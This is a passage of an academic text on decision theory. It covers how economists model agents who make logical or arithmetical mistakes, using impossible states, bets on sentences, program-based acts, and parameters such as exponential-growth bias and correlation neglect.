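Economists usually infer credences from choices using a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility for some credences and values. In Savage's theorem, the modeller supplies the states, and the agent's choices determine her credences in them. A modeller who wants to describe arithmetical mistakes may not know which states to supply, so several economists and computer scientists have proved theorems in which the modeller derives the states from the agent's choices too.

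### Three objections to choosing the states in advance

Lipman starts from his example of the man who can take either $100 or a box that holds $200 unless the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1. Suppose the box does hold $200, but he takes the $100. The quickest way to model him is to add a state in which the digit is 1 and apply Savage's theory to the larger set of states. Lipman has three objections to this.

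One problem with this approach is that it makes the agent's task harder. In Savage's theory, she must have preferences over every function from states to outcomes. If the man can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits and thinks that each could be any number from 0 to 9, the model needs at least 100,000 states, although only one is possible. An act that was a single amount of money becomes a list of at least 100,000 amounts. It seems odd to model someone who can't calculate well by assuming that he can rank all these lists consistently.

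The modeller also needs a reason to include some impossible states and leave out others. Lipman's last objection is that Savage's theory relies on the choices an agent would make after learning that the true state is in a particular set, and some of this information makes no sense once the model includes impossible states. Suppose three envelopes, A, B and C, contain unknown amounts of money. It is hard to say which one a sensible person would choose after learning that A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A.

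Lipman treats impossible states the way economists already treat credences, as part of a description of someone's choices. The modeller starts with only the possible states and the ordinary acts. When the man takes the $100, his choice shows that he thinks the box might be empty, so the modeller adds a state in which it is empty. The man doesn't have to rank acts defined on impossible states or imagine learning a contradiction. It also doesn't matter how he could carry out the model's calculations, because the model only describes his choices.

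### Lipman's construction

To see how this works for the builder, suppose that she has quoted for two rooms, one 17 by 23 tiles and the other 17 by 24, and that the client will choose one of them. The smaller room needs 391 tiles and the larger one needs 408. The client might tell her any of three things:

- "It's the 17 by 23 room."
- "It's the 17 by 24 room."
- "The room needs 408 tiles."

The modeller then takes these steps.

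1. He decides which sets of sentences are consistent. "It's the 17 by 24 room" and "The room needs 408 tiles" can be true together, but neither fits with "It's the 17 by 23 room."
2. He takes the largest consistent sets as the ordinary states, so there is one state for each room. A sentence is true in a state if it belongs to the set, and false if it doesn't.
3. He describes each act by its outcome in these states. Ordering 400 tiles costs $400 for the smaller room and $450 for the larger one. Ordering 410 costs $410 for either.
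4. For each consistent set of sentences, he finds out how she would rank the acts after hearing those sentences and thinking about them for as long as she is going to.
5. He compares the rankings. Two sets of sentences are logically equivalent if they are true in the same ordinary states. She *recognizes* the equivalence if she also ranks the acts in the same way after hearing either set.

Given the two rooms, "It's the 17 by 24 room" is logically equivalent to "The room needs 408 tiles." But she orders 400 tiles after hearing the first sentence and 410 after hearing the second, so she doesn't recognize the equivalence. The standard model can't describe her, because in that model both sentences rule out the same ordinary state and so lead to the same order. Suppose that if the client tells her both, she chooses as she would if he had told her only the number.

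Lipman uses these comparisons to define what it means for one set of sentences, I, to be *more informative* to the agent than another, J. In symbols, where ≈ stands for a recognized equivalence:

I is more informative than J if I ≈ J, or if I ≈ (I and J together)

The idea is that if hearing statement J after statement I makes no difference to the agent, then statement I already gave her the information in J. So to the builder, "The room needs 408 tiles" is more informative than "It's the 17 by 24 room".

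Finally, the modeller looks for an extended set of states such that two sets of sentences are true in exactly the same states if and only if the agent recognizes them as equivalent. For the builder, adding one impossible state is enough.

| | 17 by 23 | 17 by 24, needs 408 | 17 by 24, does not need 408 (impossible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 400 | $400 | $450 | $400 |
| Order 410 | $410 | $410 | $410 |

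After she hears that it's the 17 by 24 room, two states are left. If her credences in them are then 0.1 and 0.9, the smaller order has an expected cost of $405, and she places it. After she hears that the room needs 408 tiles, only the middle state is left, and she orders 410.

Lipman proves that a suitable extended set of states exists exactly when the "more informative" relation meets two conditions. The relation must be transitive, and one set of sentences must be more informative than another exactly when it is more informative than each sentence in the other. In every extended state where a set of sentences is true, any less informative set is also true.

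For the agent to maximize expected utility over these states, a utility function must also be able to represent her ranking after each set of sentences. Lipman shows that these conditions are necessary, and that they are sufficient if the list of sentences includes a contradiction, which the modeller can easily add. The result would be almost trivial without the requirement that her credences give some weight to the ordinary states that fit what she has heard.

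### Two builders the theorem leaves out

Lipman admits that transitivity excludes an agent with a fixed amount of time or other resources for calculating. Suppose the builder has time for only one step. If the client tells her that the room is 17 by 24, she can work out that it needs 340 + 68 tiles, but she has to order before she can work out that this is 408. If he tells her that it needs 340 + 68 tiles, she can work out that it needs 408. No extended set of states can represent this, because if "17 by 24" is true only in states where "340 + 68" is true, and "340 + 68" only in states where "408" is true, then "17 by 24" is true only in states where "408" is true.

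The other condition is also demanding. Suppose a builder knows the dimensions and is not surprised to hear that 17 × 20 = 340, or that 17 × 4 = 68. Neither remark alone changes her order, but when she hears both, she adds the two numbers and orders 410. The dimensions are then more informative to her than each remark separately, but not more than the two together, which violates the condition. Lipman calls this kind of situation "quite plausible".

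These are fairly common ways to get a sum wrong. Running out of time is the most obvious reason a bounded agent makes mistakes, and the builder who has to hear both products resembles Lewis with his street and his railroad. The theorem suits people whose error is stable better than people who would find the answer if they kept working.

### What the choices leave open

Even when an extended set of states exists, the agent's choices don't determine which set it is. In the example, the modeller added a state in which the room is 17 by 24 but does not need 408 tiles. He could instead have added a state in which the room is both 17 by 23 and 17 by 24, and does not need 408 tiles. Both states fit the builder's three possible orders equally well, although the two states seem to describe quite different mistakes.

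Lipman shows that if we also assume the agent always recognizes when one sentence implies another, the modeller needs only impossible states built from ordinary ones. The modeller builds them by keeping only what is true in all of several ordinary states, by combining everything true in any of them, or by doing both in turn. This result does not apply to the builder, because she fails to see that "It's the 17 by 24 room" implies "The room needs 408 tiles".

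Her choices don't determine her credences either, because the theorem doesn't limit what an act leads to in an impossible state. Suppose the modeller decides that 400 tiles would cost $360 in the impossible state instead of $400. With a credence of 1/2 in each of the two states that fit "17 by 24", the expected cost of ordering 400 is then ½ × $450 + ½ × $360 = $405, the same as before. In his proof, Lipman gives equal probability to all the states he uses and adjusts the outcomes until they match the agent's choices. He suggests looking for natural restrictions on these outcomes. Without them, the theorem can't show that the builder is 90% confident in 398.

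Needing extra states to model an agent's choices does not prove that she has made a logical mistake. Under the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same outcome in some state, the choice between them should not depend on what that outcome is. An agent can recognize every logical equivalence yet violate this principle, so that no credences over the ordinary states fit her choices. Lipman shows that, under fairly weak conditions, a modeller can still represent her as maximizing expected utility by extending the set of states.

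The data are also hard to collect. The modeller has to know how the agent would choose after every consistent set of sentences, and Lipman concedes that it is unclear whether anyone could observe enough of these choices to test the model conclusively.

### Bets on sentences

In *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026) try to rely only on choices that are easier to observe. They begin with bets that pay a fixed amount if at least one sentence on a list is true, and nothing otherwise. The person doesn't have to receive any information before choosing, and the modeller doesn't have to describe any states to her.

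In an earlier version of the paper (2023), Piermont and Zuazo-Garin point out that describing the states is a problem because Lipman's acts depend only on the truly possible states, so a modeller who offers them tells the agent which states are real. For example, a builder who reads a price list that gives the cost of 400 tiles as "$400 for the 17 by 23 room, $450 for the 17 by 24 room" learns from it that 400 tiles won't cover the larger room.

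Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's model has three parts: a set of subjective states, a truth assignment, which lists the states in which the person takes each sentence to be true, and a measure of how likely she thinks each set of states is. The value of a bet is then

value = x × L(t(Φ))

Here x is the payoff, Φ is the list of winning sentences, t(Φ) is the set of states where at least one of them is true, and L is the likelihood of that set, between 0 and 1. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin call this interpretation-dependent expected utility. The standard model requires t to obey logic, so that "A and B" is true only in states where A is true. Their model drops this requirement, and the modeller infers t from the agent's bets.

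The formula fits a person's choices if they meet a few conditions. Her ranking of the bets must be complete, transitive and continuous. She must never prefer a bet that, as she sees it, pays out in fewer cases, and all bets with a payoff of zero must be equally good to her. She must prefer higher payoffs, unless she thinks the bet can't win, and multiplying the payoffs of two bets by the same number must not reverse her preference. These conditions do not guarantee that L is an ordinary probability. That requires further conditions, which ensure that the likelihoods of non-overlapping sets of states add up to the likelihood of their union.

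### What Linda's bets would show

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin illustrate the model with an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Their subjects read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The subjects then ranked three statements by how likely they were. Most of them (85%) ranked "Linda is active in the feminist movement" first, "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" second, and "Linda is a bank teller" last. These subjects judged a conjunction more likely than one of its parts, although Linda can't be a feminist bank teller without being a bank teller.

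Suppose a subject's likelihoods are 1/2 for "feminist", 1/4 for "feminist bank teller" and 1/8 for "bank teller". Bets that pay $8 on these statements are worth $4, $2 and $1 to her. One explanation is that she reads "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", and "feminist" as "feminist who is not a bank teller". People often add such qualifications. If someone says "These are my friends Ani and John, and John is from Australia", we assume Ani isn't. On this reading, the three statements are true in different states, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and a state where none of them is true has the remaining 1/8.

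But the same three prices fit other explanations. She might see that a feminist bank teller is a feminist, but not that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The states where "feminist bank teller" is true, with a total probability of 1/4, would then be among those where "feminist" is true. Or her logic might be perfect and her likelihoods faulty, so that she sees that one case is included in another but still considers the included case more likely. To tell these explanations apart, an observer has to offer bets with two winning sentences.

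| An $8 bet that wins if Linda is | She adds unspoken qualifications | She misses only one implication | Her logic is perfect but her likelihoods are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| a feminist | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| a feminist bank teller | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| a bank teller | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| a bank teller or a feminist bank teller | $3 | $3 | $1 |
| a feminist or a feminist bank teller | $6 | $4 | $4 |

The last two bets list both statements as separate winning conditions. If she understands that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller, she will pay nothing extra to add "feminist bank teller" to a bet that already wins on "bank teller".

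Piermont and Zuazo-Garin also consider whether subjects read "and" as "either", as in "He invited friends and colleagues." This would explain why subjects ranked the conjunction above "bank teller". But the conjunction would then be true whenever "feminist" was, so it would be at least as likely as "feminist", yet most subjects ranked "feminist" first.

### Testing whether she sees an implication

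In Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's general test, a person perceives that A implies B if adding A as a winning condition never changes the value of a bet that already wins when B is true, whatever the bet's other winning conditions are. If L is an ordinary probability, it is enough to compare a bet on B alone with the same bet after A is added.

Let A be "17 × 24 = 408" and B be "24 × 17 = 408". Suppose that a bet paying $100 if A is true, and the same bet on B, are each worth $10 to the builder. These equal prices don't prove that she knows the order of the numbers doesn't matter. If she does know, a bet paying $100 if at least one of the sentences is true is still worth only $10 to her. If she treats them as unrelated calculations, each with an independent 0.1 chance that she got it wrong, that bet is worth $19, because the probability that at least one sentence is true is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

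Bets on single sentences therefore cannot reveal some mistakes. An earlier version of Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's paper makes this precise by comparing an agent who has ordinary probabilities but faulty logic with one who has perfect logic but unusual likelihoods. If the first agent gives the same price to logically equivalent sentences, then some agent of the second kind would pay exactly the same for every bet on a single sentence, so these prices cannot show that the first agent's logic is at fault.

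Single-sentence bets do reveal the builder's mistake when the builder prices equivalent sentences differently. Suppose the builder multiplies 24 × 17 more carefully and will pay $90 for the bet on B but still only $10 for the bet on A. Someone who understood multiplication perfectly would take A and B to be true in the same states, so no likelihoods could explain the two prices.

The test is also uninformative about sentences to which the agent gives zero credence. A builder who is certain that 17 × 24 = 398 thinks a bet on "17 × 24 = 408" can't win, so adding that sentence as a second way to win a bet on snow tomorrow doesn't change the bet's value to her. By the definition, she perceives that "17 × 24 = 408" implies that it will snow. This matches the rule in ordinary logic that a contradiction implies everything, but we can't tell from her bets whether she sees a connection between two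 sentences or just rules one of them out.

### What the bets require

This extra data lets the modeller learn more about the states. If the bets involve a finite number of sentences and the person's preferences are transitive, her bets determine a unique set of states, apart from labels and redundant states. Lipman's method doesn't guarantee uniqueness. But the states identified this way specify only which sentences can be true together. If in one state the floor is 17 by 24 and needs 398 tiles, her bets won't show whether the error is in the first product or the final addition, unless she can bet on sentences that mention those steps.

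Adding sentences for the steps quickly increases the number of bets. Five sentences, such as those in the chain from the floor's dimensions to 408, can form 31 different lists of winning conditions, and ten can form 1,023. The bets may also change the beliefs that the modeller wants to measure. A bet that pays on either "17 × 24 = 408" or "24 × 17 = 408" puts the two sentences side by side, which could lead the builder to notice that they are the same multiplication.

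Perceived implication is transitive if the person's preferences are. So if each step in the chain passes the test, the builder must also perceive that the dimensions imply 408. If she doesn't, at least one step fails the test, and some bet shows which. This is Elga and Rayo's argument about obvious steps, restated in terms of bets. A builder who accepts each step on its own but can't put the steps together either has intransitive preferences or changes her mind between bets, so one set of states can't represent her.

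Piermont and Zuazo-Garin apply the model to a voting experiment by the economists Esponda and Vespa. A hidden colour is red or blue with equal probability. The subject gets a hint that is right two times out of three, then votes for a colour alongside two computers that are given the correct one. If the colour is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with probability 2/3 and otherwise red. The subject wins $20 if the majority is right.

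The subject's vote matters only when the two computers disagree, which can happen only when the colour is blue, so she should vote blue whatever the hint is. About 80% of subjects had not worked this out even after 40 rounds, but subjects did much better when they saw the computers' votes before voting. In Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's model, a typical subject perceives that "the colour is red" implies that each computer votes red, but not that "my vote decides the result" implies "the colour is blue". Her states therefore include one in which the colour is red, both computers have voted red, and her vote still decides the result. Seeing one computer vote blue rules out every state in which the colour is red, so she no longer needs to perceive the second implication.

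This is a neat account of why seeing the votes helps, but the experimenters did not offer the subjects any of the bets the theory requires. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin assume which implications the subjects perceived, based partly on how the subjects voted.

### When the wording settles the price

Ordering tiles is more complicated than betting because an order can have several outcomes. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin extend their model to acts that pay different amounts depending on which sentences are true. If two of those sentences are incompatible but the agent thinks they could both be true, she may not be able to tell what an act would pay.

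For example, suppose the supplier's terms for 400 tiles are "$400 if 398 tiles fill the floor, $450 if the floor is 17 by 24." For someone who multiplies correctly, the first condition never applies to this floor. But the builder gives a credence of 0.9 to a state in which both conditions are true. Her expected cost is $405 if she assumes she would pay the lower price in that state, and $450 if she assumes she would pay the higher one.

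Piermont and Zuazo-Garin propose a cautious rule, under which she strictly prefers one act to another only if the first does better on every reading of both. The larger order costs $410, which is between $405 and $450, so under this rule she strictly prefers neither. The earlier version of the paper also has a rule for breaking such deadlocks by comparing the worst readings, and under that rule she orders 410 tiles. The new wording has changed her order, although its terms are arithmetically equivalent to the old ones.

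### Acts as programs

Economists call this a framing effect, and *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern 2018) gives it as one reason to build a decision theory out of descriptions. The paper argues that people choose between options such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", and make plans such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, and otherwise buy Google", without being given a set of states. In this theory, an act is a short program of basic choices and yes-or-no tests, joined by "if … then … else". The modeller constructs both the states and the outcomes from the agent's preferences among programs.

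One of their examples is a 1982 study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many patients out of 100 would be alive after the treatment, after one year and after five years. Others read how many would have died by each of those times. The figures were equivalent, since 90 out of 100 living means 10 dying. Yet 18% preferred radiation when they read about survival, and 44% did when they read about deaths.

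Blume and colleagues treat "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" as separate tests, and their theory does not require an agent to consider them equivalent. To represent a more sophisticated agent, the modeller can add the equivalence of the two tests to the *axioms*, the tests that the agent takes to be true in every state.

The builder's mistake works in the same way. Compare these two programs:

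- If the room is 17 by 24, order 410 tiles, and otherwise order 400.
- If the room needs 408 tiles, order 410, and otherwise order 400.

For the two rooms described earlier, the two programs always produce the same order. A builder who has "the 17 by 24 room needs 408 tiles" among her axioms is indifferent between the programs. The actual builder lacks this axiom and prefers the second program, because she thinks the first would probably make her buy 410 tiles when 400 would be enough.

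The main condition in Blume and colleagues' theorem is called *cancellation*. Suppose the builder knows she is tiling the 17 by 24 room and compares two pairs of programs. The first pair is "always order 400 tiles" and "always order 410". The second is "order 410 if the room needs 408 tiles, and otherwise 400" and "order 400 if the room needs 408 tiles, and otherwise 410". Whether or not the room needs 408 tiles, each pair contains one program that orders 400 and one that orders 410. If her preferences satisfy cancellation, she therefore can't prefer both conditional programs to the unconditional ones they are matched with.

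Her expected costs satisfy this rule. With a credence of 0.1 in 408, the sensible conditional program costs $401 and its reverse costs $414, while always ordering 400 costs $405 and always ordering 410 costs $410. Both pairs add up to $815. Since the sensible program costs $4 less than always ordering 400, its reverse must cost $4 more than always ordering 410.

Blume and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences meet a general form of this condition exactly when the modeller can represent them as expected utility over some set of states and outcomes. If the agent can compare every pair of programs, one probability function and one utility function are enough. Each state can then be a set of answers, one for each test, that is consistent with her axioms.

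The theorem needs only the programs at stake, so an observer doesn't have to ask about every imaginable act, but the observer also learns less. The builder ranks the four programs in the order sensible, always 400, always 410, reverse. Even if we assume that she cares only about money and expects the usual prices, this ranking fits any credence in 408 strictly between 0 and 0.2. Since Blume and colleagues let the modeller construct the outcomes, the ranking also fits many other combinations of credences and values. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin object that cancellation depends on additive probabilities, so the theory, unlike their two-sentence bets, can't separate mistakes in logic from mistakes about likelihood.

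This version of the theory also limits which mistakes the agent can make. Cancellation makes her indifferent between any two programs that are equivalent under her axioms and the rules for "and" and "not". The builder can lack an axiom about multiplication, but she can't misjudge the logic of a complicated sentence like the one in Watson's bet. To allow mistakes of that kind, Blume and colleagues permit nonstandard interpretations of the tests, which are essentially impossible worlds.

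### Acts as descriptions

In Blume and colleagues' theory, only the tests have to be sentences, and a basic choice such as "order 410 tiles" can lead to any outcome the modeller chooses. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) describes the choices in sentences too. Its basic acts have the form do(φ), which means making the sentence φ true. For example, a policy-maker deciding whether to raise the minimum wage to $15 compares do(the minimum wage is $15) with doing nothing.

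A description like this doesn't specify whether businesses will close or whether employers will replace workers with machines. Bjorndahl and Halpern fill in such details with an idea from Stalnaker's work on counterfactuals, sentences about what would happen if something were the case. In each state, do(φ) leads to the closest state in which φ is true. Which state counts as closest depends on the agent, and the modeller infers it, along with her credences and values, from her preferences. Two policy-makers can therefore agree that the act will raise the wage to $15 but disagree about its other effects.

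This lets the wording of an act affect someone's choice, even if the act involves no test. Bjorndahl and Halpern suggest that people might react differently to a law that guarantees every citizen $15 for each hour they work and a law that makes every business owner pay at least $15 an hour. Similarly, the builder could prefer do(17 × 24 tiles are on site) to do(408 tiles are on site), although both describe the same delivery. If the modeller treats the two sentences as separate, the builder's closest state for the first may be one with 398 tiles on site and a smaller bill.

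The approach may also help to explain why the man in Field's example, who thinks he can trisect a 60-degree angle, picks up a compass. Access tables had trouble explaining this. Bjorndahl and Halpern require only that each act's description be true in some state of the model. "I trisect this angle" meets this requirement if it is a basic sentence with no geometry attached, and the man can then expect do(I trisect this angle) to lead to a state he likes. But the modeller has to leave out the geometry himself, just as he left out the multiplication for the builder.

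## Modelling one known mistake with a parameter

When economists already know which mistake people tend to make, they often keep the ordinary possible states and let the agent work out the results of her options with a wrong formula. A number in the formula, called a parameter, measures how far wrong she is.

Cozic's extended states also pair a possible state with mistaken consequences, but the modeller has to supply each consequence separately instead of using a formula to generate them all from one number.

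The builder's mistake is a poor fit for this method. If the modeller assumes that she always gets 398/408, or about 97.5%, of the right answer, he will predict that she expects a 34 by 24 floor, which needs 816 tiles, to need 796. If he assumes that she always ends up ten tiles short, he will predict 806. Her one wrong answer fits both formulas, and if it was a random slip, neither will predict her next one. The method needs a mistake that people make in the same way on many questions, such as ignoring compound interest.

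### Neglecting interest on interest

If you leave $1,000 in an account at 7% annual interest for 30 years, it grows to $1,000 × 1.07³⁰, or about $7,612, because each year you also earn interest on the earlier interest. Someone who counts only the $70 earned each year on the original $1,000 expects $3,100. This tendency to underestimate compound growth is called exponential-growth bias.

The economists Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, measure the bias with a number α. An agent with α = 1 calculates correctly, and an agent with α = 0 ignores compounding completely. If the interest rate in period s is i(s), the agent expects each dollar to grow to

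p = [the product, over all periods s, of (1 + α × i(s))] + [the sum, over all periods s, of (1 − α) × i(s)]

When the rate is the same number i in each of n periods, this becomes

p = (1 + αi)ⁿ + n(1 − α)i

Levy and Tasoff compare this to an account in which a fraction α of the interest compounds and the rest goes under the mattress. For $1,000 at 7% over 30 years, the two parts of the formula give these amounts:

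| α | Compounding part | Interest under the mattress | Total she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $2,100 | $3,100 |
| 0.6 | $3,436 | $840 | $4,276 |
| 1 | $7,612 | $0 | $7,612 |

Over two periods, the true growth factor is (1 + i)² = 1 + 2i + i², where i² is the interest on interest. The formula gives 1 + 2i + α²i², so an agent with α = 0.6 counts only 36% of the interest on interest. Over one period there is no interest on interest, so every value of α gives the right answer.

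### From the formula to choices

At 9% a year, $100 grows to $237 in ten years, but under the formula an agent with α = 0 expects $190. So if she wants the money in ten years, she will turn down $100 now for a promise of $200 then, although investing the $100 would leave her with $37 more. She also overvalues income that arrives late, so she thinks she is richer than she is, which encourages her to spend too much early in life.

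The bias can cost borrowers much more. Levy and Tasoff mention a British payday lender that advertised loans at "1 percent per day". At that rate, a $100 debt with no fees or repayments grows to about $3,778 in a year, but a borrower with α = 0 expects to owe $465. If the lender quoted the equivalent yearly rate instead, there would be only one period and she would get the amount right. So the modeller has to take the length of a period from the wording of the offer, and arithmetically equivalent wordings can lead to different choices.

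Changing interest rates cause a different error. Suppose an investment gains 90% in one year and loses 80% in the next, turning $100 into $190 and then into $38. An agent with α = 0 adds the percentages, expects $110, and prefers the investment to keeping her $100. An economist who thought these returns were uncertain might conclude that she likes risk, when she has only made a mistake about percentages. Basu argues that the bias can lead risk-tolerant people to choose investments that are too safe and risk-averse people to choose ones that are too risky.

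The agent's expectations also change when she has learned nothing. With α = 0, she starts by expecting $3,100 from the 30-year account. After one year it holds $1,070, as she expected. But she then applies her formula to $1,070 and the remaining 29 years, and gets $1,070 × (1 + 29 × 0.07) = $3,242. In the standard model, an agent who could foresee this revision would already have made it. Levy and Tasoff prove that an agent who underestimates compounding keeps raising her spending plans while she has savings and lowering them while she is in debt.

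This pattern helps distinguish a wrong formula from *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to the present. Someone who knows she is present-biased may benefit from committing herself to a savings plan. But Goda, Levy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias* that someone with exponential-growth bias would be committing herself to a miscalculation. She would do better to keep her plans flexible.

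### Measuring the parameter

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, introduced the bias to economics using US household surveys from 1977 and 1983. Respondents estimated how much they would repay in total for a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. A total of $1,200 implies a rate of about 35% a year, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Someone might instead say 20%, because $200 is 20% of $1,000. About 98% of respondents gave a rate that was too low. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between them.

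In a companion paper, Stango and Zinman found evidence that lenders take advantage of the bias. The gap between the rates paid by the most and least biased borrowers was smaller where regulators enforced interest-rate disclosure rules.

Levy and Tasoff wanted a more direct measure than one unpaid survey question. They recruited 569 members of a panel chosen to represent US households and paid them for accurate answers to ten questions about pairs of assets. In one question, asset A starts at $100 and grows by 10% each period, while asset B doesn't grow. Participants had to say what B must be worth at the start for the two to be equal after 20 periods. The right answer is about $673, and someone with α = 0 would say $300. People had a week to answer and could use calculators or ask friends.

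For each person, Levy and Tasoff then found the value of α that made this quantity as small as possible:

the average, over the ten questions, of [(her answer − the formula's answer for α) / the correct answer]²

About a third of the sample had an α of zero, and only 4% had one very close to 1. The median α was about 0.6. Levy and Tasoff also had financial records for 296 of the participants. Among people with similar incomes, ages and education, those with α = 1 had 55–90% more assets than those with α = 0, depending on how the researchers weighted the sample. This doesn't prove that the bias causes people to save less, since people with savings may learn about compounding from them.

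Goda and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2014–15 with 2,315 people from two national panels and five questions. They classified 32% of people as treating growth as linear, 39% as between linear and accurate, 20% as accurate and 9% as overestimating growth. After controlling for income, education, general financial literacy, cognitive ability and other factors, they found that a difference of one standard deviation in α, about 0.49, was associated with a difference of about $20,000, or 11%, in retirement savings at age 65. This suggests that α measures something more specific than being good at tests.

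The evidence on debt is more mixed. In the same study, people with lower α were more likely to take payday loans, but α did not predict their mortgages, other debts or net worth. The link between α and retirement savings was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used the logarithm of savings.

A parameter estimated from choices depends on what the modeller assumes about the agent's values. Königsheim, Lukas and Nöth (2018), in *Individual preferences and the exponential growth bias*, estimated the bias from choices on price lists. When they allowed each extra dollar to matter less than the one before, the estimated bias was about half as large.

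Economists who ignore the bias can also mistake an arithmetical error for impatience. Levy and Tasoff simulated people who neglected compounding completely but cared as much about next year as about this year. When they analysed the simulated data on the assumption that everyone calculates correctly, they estimated that these people gave next year only 68% as much weight as this year.

### When the order of the numbers matters

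A formula also has to take the right inputs. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who ran the Linda experiment, described a good example in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw

8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1

and another group saw

1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8

The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second. The correct answer is 40,320 in both cases.

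Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people multiply the first few numbers from left to right and then adjust upwards, but not enough. The first three numbers multiply to 336 in the descending order and only 6 in the ascending order, so the two groups adjust from very different starting points.

The true product is the same for both orders, so a formula that depends only on the true product can't fit both medians. The formula has to include the order of the numbers. Multiplying the product of the first three numbers by a constant would also fail, because it would make one estimate 56 times as large as the other, while the actual medians differ by a factor of about 4.4.

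The experiment also makes it more believable that the builder could give different answers for 17 × 24 and 24 × 17. She could know that the order doesn't matter and still estimate each differently if she never compares them.

### Returns that cannot occur together

Other models concern mistakes about how several quantities combine. In Ellis and Piccione (2017), *Correlation misperception in choice*, an investor chooses a portfolio of assets but may misjudge how their returns move together. She assigns a probability to each possible joint distribution, which specifies how likely each combination of returns is, and then maximizes expected utility as usual.

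For example, suppose there is a 1/2 chance of rain tomorrow. Ticket A pays $100 if it rains, and ticket B pays $100 if it doesn't. Together they always pay exactly $100. An investor who treats the tickets as unrelated would calculate like this:

| Combination | Her probability | True probability | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tickets pay | 1/4 | 0 | $200 |
| Only A pays | 1/4 | 1/2 | $100 |
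| Only B pays | 1/4 | 1/2 | $100 |
| Neither pays | 1/4 | 0 | $0 |

She is right about each ticket on its own, but half of her probability is on combinations that cannot occur. If her utility is the square root of the money she receives, a sure $100 is worth 10 to her and the pair of tickets is worth

1/4 × √200 + 1/2 × √100 + 1/4 × 0 ≈ 8.54

This is the utility of about $73, so she would sell the pair for $73 even though it is certain to pay $100.

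A single number can represent a partial mistake. Let k be her credence that the tickets are unrelated, and 1 − k her credence that exactly one of them will pay. The pair then has an expected utility of about 10 − 1.46k for her. If the lowest price she would accept for it is $86, which has a utility of √86, or about 9.27, then k is about 0.5.

The two impossible combinations are in effect impossible states, but the modeller doesn't have to choose them one by one, because he gets them by recombining payments that are each possible. Building them this way rules out many absurd beliefs. For instance, the investor can't expect the pair to pay $300, because neither ticket ever pays more than $100.

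Ellis and Piccione also give conditions on choices that are equivalent to their model. *Correlation Concern* (2021) restates the evidence of a mistake as a strict preference between two portfolios whose payoffs are always equal. That paper describes a more cautious investor, who considers a set of ways the assets might be related and judges each portfolio by its worst expected utility in that set. If she thinks the two tickets might always pay together, her worst case is an equal chance of $200 and nothing. With the same utilities, she would sell the pair for $50.

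The test doesn't show whether the mistake is logical. An investor might undervalue the tickets because she doesn't know that both depend on rain, which is ignorance of a fact. In slides from 2019, Ellis and Piccione quote Michael Lewis's account of bond traders who thought the correlation between certain subprime bonds was 30% when it was 100%. The traders could have made that mistake by misjudging the housing market, without an error in logic. The investor's mistake is closer to the builder's if she knows what each ticket depends on but doesn't put the two facts together.

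Experiments suggest that people neglect such connections even when they have the relevant information. Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman (2024), in *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching*, ran three experiments in which participants applied to imaginary schools. In some scenarios the schools assessed applicants independently, and in others they shared a ranking. A shared ranking makes a safe choice more valuable, because a student ranked too low for one school is probably ranked too low for similar ones. Yet participants applied more ambitiously under the shared ranking and left out attractive safe options.

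### Mistakes outside the formula

With a parameter, the modeller can make a prediction for every interest rate and period of time, and can estimate the parameter from a few survey questions. Neither impossible worlds nor access tables have produced comparable data. However, the model cannot represent any other mistake.

Levy and Tasoff's participants made many other mistakes. When asked what $100 would be worth after one period at 4%, about a quarter of them did not answer $104, which is the answer for every value of α. In another set of questions, people estimated the final value of an account that received regular payments, and a third of the answers were lower than the sum of the payments. Ignoring compounding can't explain this, because even simple interest would bring the balance above the total paid in.

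The model also assumes that the agent doesn't break the problem into steps. Someone who gets one year's interest right could calculate each year's balance from the previous one and reach $7,612 without knowing the formula for compound growth. The steps are like the obvious ones that lead from the floor's dimensions to 408 tiles. To see whether people take such steps, Levy and Tasoff asked how much must go into an account that grows for ten periods to match one that grows for nine at the same rate. Answering correctly requires calculating only one period's interest, but 67% of people made an error in the direction the bias predicts and only 19% were right.

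The formula also does not describe what happens when someone checks a calculation. In Levy and Tasoff's survey, the 6% of people who reported using an online calculator had a median α of 0.96, compared with 0.56 for the others. Either the calculators helped or more careful people used them. Goda and colleagues suggest treating α as the result of effort, attention, ability and the available tools, so the same person could have different values on different occasions. The modeller would need a theory of when each value applies, much as he needs a way to divide an access table into rows.

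Teaching can change the parameter too. In Foltice (2025), *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World*, participants answered questions about savings and inflation, with and without a calculator. They showed the bias in all four combinations, but it fell sharply after a tutorial of five to ten minutes, so a value of α measured before the tutorial would have predicted their later answers badly.

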